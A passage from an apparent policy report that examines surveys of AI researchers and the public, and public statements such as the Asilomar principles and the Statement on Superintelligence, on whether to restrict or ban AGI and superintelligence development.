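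Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other AI with a body, so the AGI figures may come from only a couple of hundred people. Respondents answered more than a year before the Hugging Face incident.

In the same report, the chapter on ethics and safety calls it "morally wrong" to build AI that has a "significant chance" of wiping out humanity. This is the panel's opinion, not a survey result, but probably few researchers would reject it. Researchers do disagree about whether AGI carries such a chance.

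The usual evidence on agreement among researchers is an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The organisers asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. For example, five researchers who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would produce the same median and mean.

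According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey used four versions of the question, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. A related question asked respondents to assume that AI would one day outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that 38% of respondents to that question gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

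Some researchers think the survey was badly designed. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich points out that not everyone in the field accepts that such AI will ever exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Van Erven's criticism applies to both the 38% figure and the 5% median, but Dietterich's weakens only the 38% figure, since the question behind the median didn't assume that such AI would exist. Nobody had a way to calculate an answer, so the survey is better evidence of researchers' worry than of the size of the risk.

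The 2023 survey is still a benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares researchers' answers with those of 241 language models. The choice of sample can change the result far more than the wording does. When organisers asked the audience a similar question before a Harvard event on existential risk, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already.

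Few researchers, however, mention existential risk when asked an open question about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Of the 3,718 answers, 3.4% mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. This is compatible with the 2023 results, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

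The most recent poll, conducted by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026, questioned only 103 AI researchers. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development. If both articles describe the same poll, more than a tenth wanted to stop. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible.

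Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the Cybernews poll can't show that most researchers want a slowdown. The result may mean that concern has grown since the AAAI survey, but a slowdown is also a milder proposal than a halt. More than a fifth of the respondents thought AGI already existed, so people in the sample would have understood "AGI research" differently. On this evidence, many researchers take the danger seriously, but the profession has no norm against AGI research.

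### The public

Americans seem more willing than AI researchers to accept restrictions, but how many support them depends on the alternative they are offered. The clearest evidence is AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters that compared the same temporary ban with two different alternatives. In September, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The same month, a Public First poll for Politico, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), asked 2,064 adults whether AI development should pause or continue.

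| Date and sample | Restriction | Alternative | Chose restriction | Chose alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, 1,007 likely voters | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | Disagree | 82% | 8% |
| September, over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | Oppose | 68% | 25% |
| June, 1,007 likely voters | Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
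| September, 2,064 adults | Pause AI development | Continue | 48% | 31% |
| June, 1,007 likely voters | Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

Support for the temporary ban fell by 42 percentage points when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters were rejecting the lack of regulation more than they were calling for a ban. The Data for Progress question didn't offer standards as an alternative, so some of its 68% might have preferred them. It also combined a pause with a permanent ban, so voters couldn't choose only the pause.

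The 82% result is harder to interpret. Respondents had to agree or disagree with a reasonable-sounding statement that mentioned no drawbacks, a format that tends to produce agreement. But if nobody can yet demonstrate control of a smarter-than-human machine, requiring that before one is built has the same effect as a ban. Many voters apparently support this condition but reject the word "ban", perhaps because they expect companies to meet the condition or think mandatory standards would enforce it.

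Polls that offer slower AI development as an option find broad support for it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said too fast.

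Opinion in other rich countries is similar. Public First asked its pause question in the United States, Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Support for a pause ranged from 45% to 51%, according to the Ukrainian site Irtafax. Public opinion in these countries matters for any treaty, although the poll did not include China.

Most of these polls ask about superintelligence or about AI in general, and few separate AGI from superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults that autumn, which asked about the two levels separately. For superhuman AI, 64% said that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. For expert-level AI, which is closer to AGI, the figure was 57%. More than twice as many people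 wanted to delay expert-level AI until it was proven safe (40%) as wanted it never developed (17%). The institute campaigns for restrictions and gave participants a short description of each technology first, so an independent pollster might get different figures.

People may want a delay without thinking that the research is immoral. In a survey of Americans by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI. The survey asked about AI in general, though, and someone who doesn't object to a spam filter might still object to AGI.

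In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, a third of Americans saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction, and 73% saw a high risk of it hacking secure computers, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Politicians seeking public support for restrictions might therefore do better to talk about hacking.

### Three public statements

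Researchers have also tried to agree on written limits. The three best-known attempts target self-improvement or superintelligence, and none would end AGI research as such.

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where they adopted 23 principles. Principle 22 requires strict safety and control measures for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of the participants supported. That is far more agreement than any survey has found for a halt, but principle 22 doesn't forbid anything or specify the measures.

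In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed on a set of "red lines". Under one of them, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, including by building equally or more capable systems, without explicit human approval and assistance. This rule would forbid fully automated self-improvement, but companies that use AI to write code for the next model can say they comply because people still approve the work. The rule has support from scientists in the countries that would have to enforce it.

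The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 goes further, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in", as quoted by the Future of Life Institute. According to the Center for AI Safety, it had more than 50,000 signatories within weeks, including five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, as a signatory. This range of names shows that the concern isn't confined to one political side, but because the signatories chose to sign, their number is weak evidence of how many people disagree.

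The statement's two conditions, scientific consensus and public buy-in, both depend on opinion. Polls could measure public buy-in, though the results would depend on the question asked. Scientific consensus is harder to judge because the statement sets no threshold. Because researchers disagree about whether AGI is dangerous, they have no professional norm against building it, and the work continues. Under the statement, the same disagreement would keep a ban on superintelligence in place.

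### Company staff who want a ban, and critics who don't

Several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September 2026. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't play such games, according to an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. He thought a ban on developing superintelligence would be an improvement "for the foreseeable future".

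These endorsements are notable because the signers could lose their livelihoods if the bill passed. Common Dreams also quotes Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, as saying that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. But the views of a few people who chose to speak out don't show what most employees think. The statement that more than 1,200 AI company employees signed in July asked only for the tools needed to slow down.

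Prominent opponents of prohibition have different reasons for their view. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, doubts that the danger is close. He considers current language models overrated, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. In 2023 he told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive, and that the debate about existential risk was premature until someone could design a system that learned as well as a cat. Progress in 2026 has weakened his claim that language models are overrated, but a system that proves theorems can still learn less efficiently than a cat.

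The policy writer Dean Ball argues that the Statement on Superintelligence would give governments sole control of the most powerful technology ever conceived, which he calls "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", according to the Marketing AI Institute. His criticism is strongest if governments ban private development and then build superintelligence themselves, and weaker if the ban also applies to governments, as it would under the statement's wording.

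Max Hodak, who runs a brain implant company, objects to how a ban would be enforced. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in frontier training at a New York Times DealBook panel in November 2026, Hodak replied that a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". That exaggerates what it would take to limit the largest training runs, though less so as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Stronger evidence of danger might change LeCun's mind, but it wouldn't address Ball's and Hodak's worry about the power a ban would give governments.
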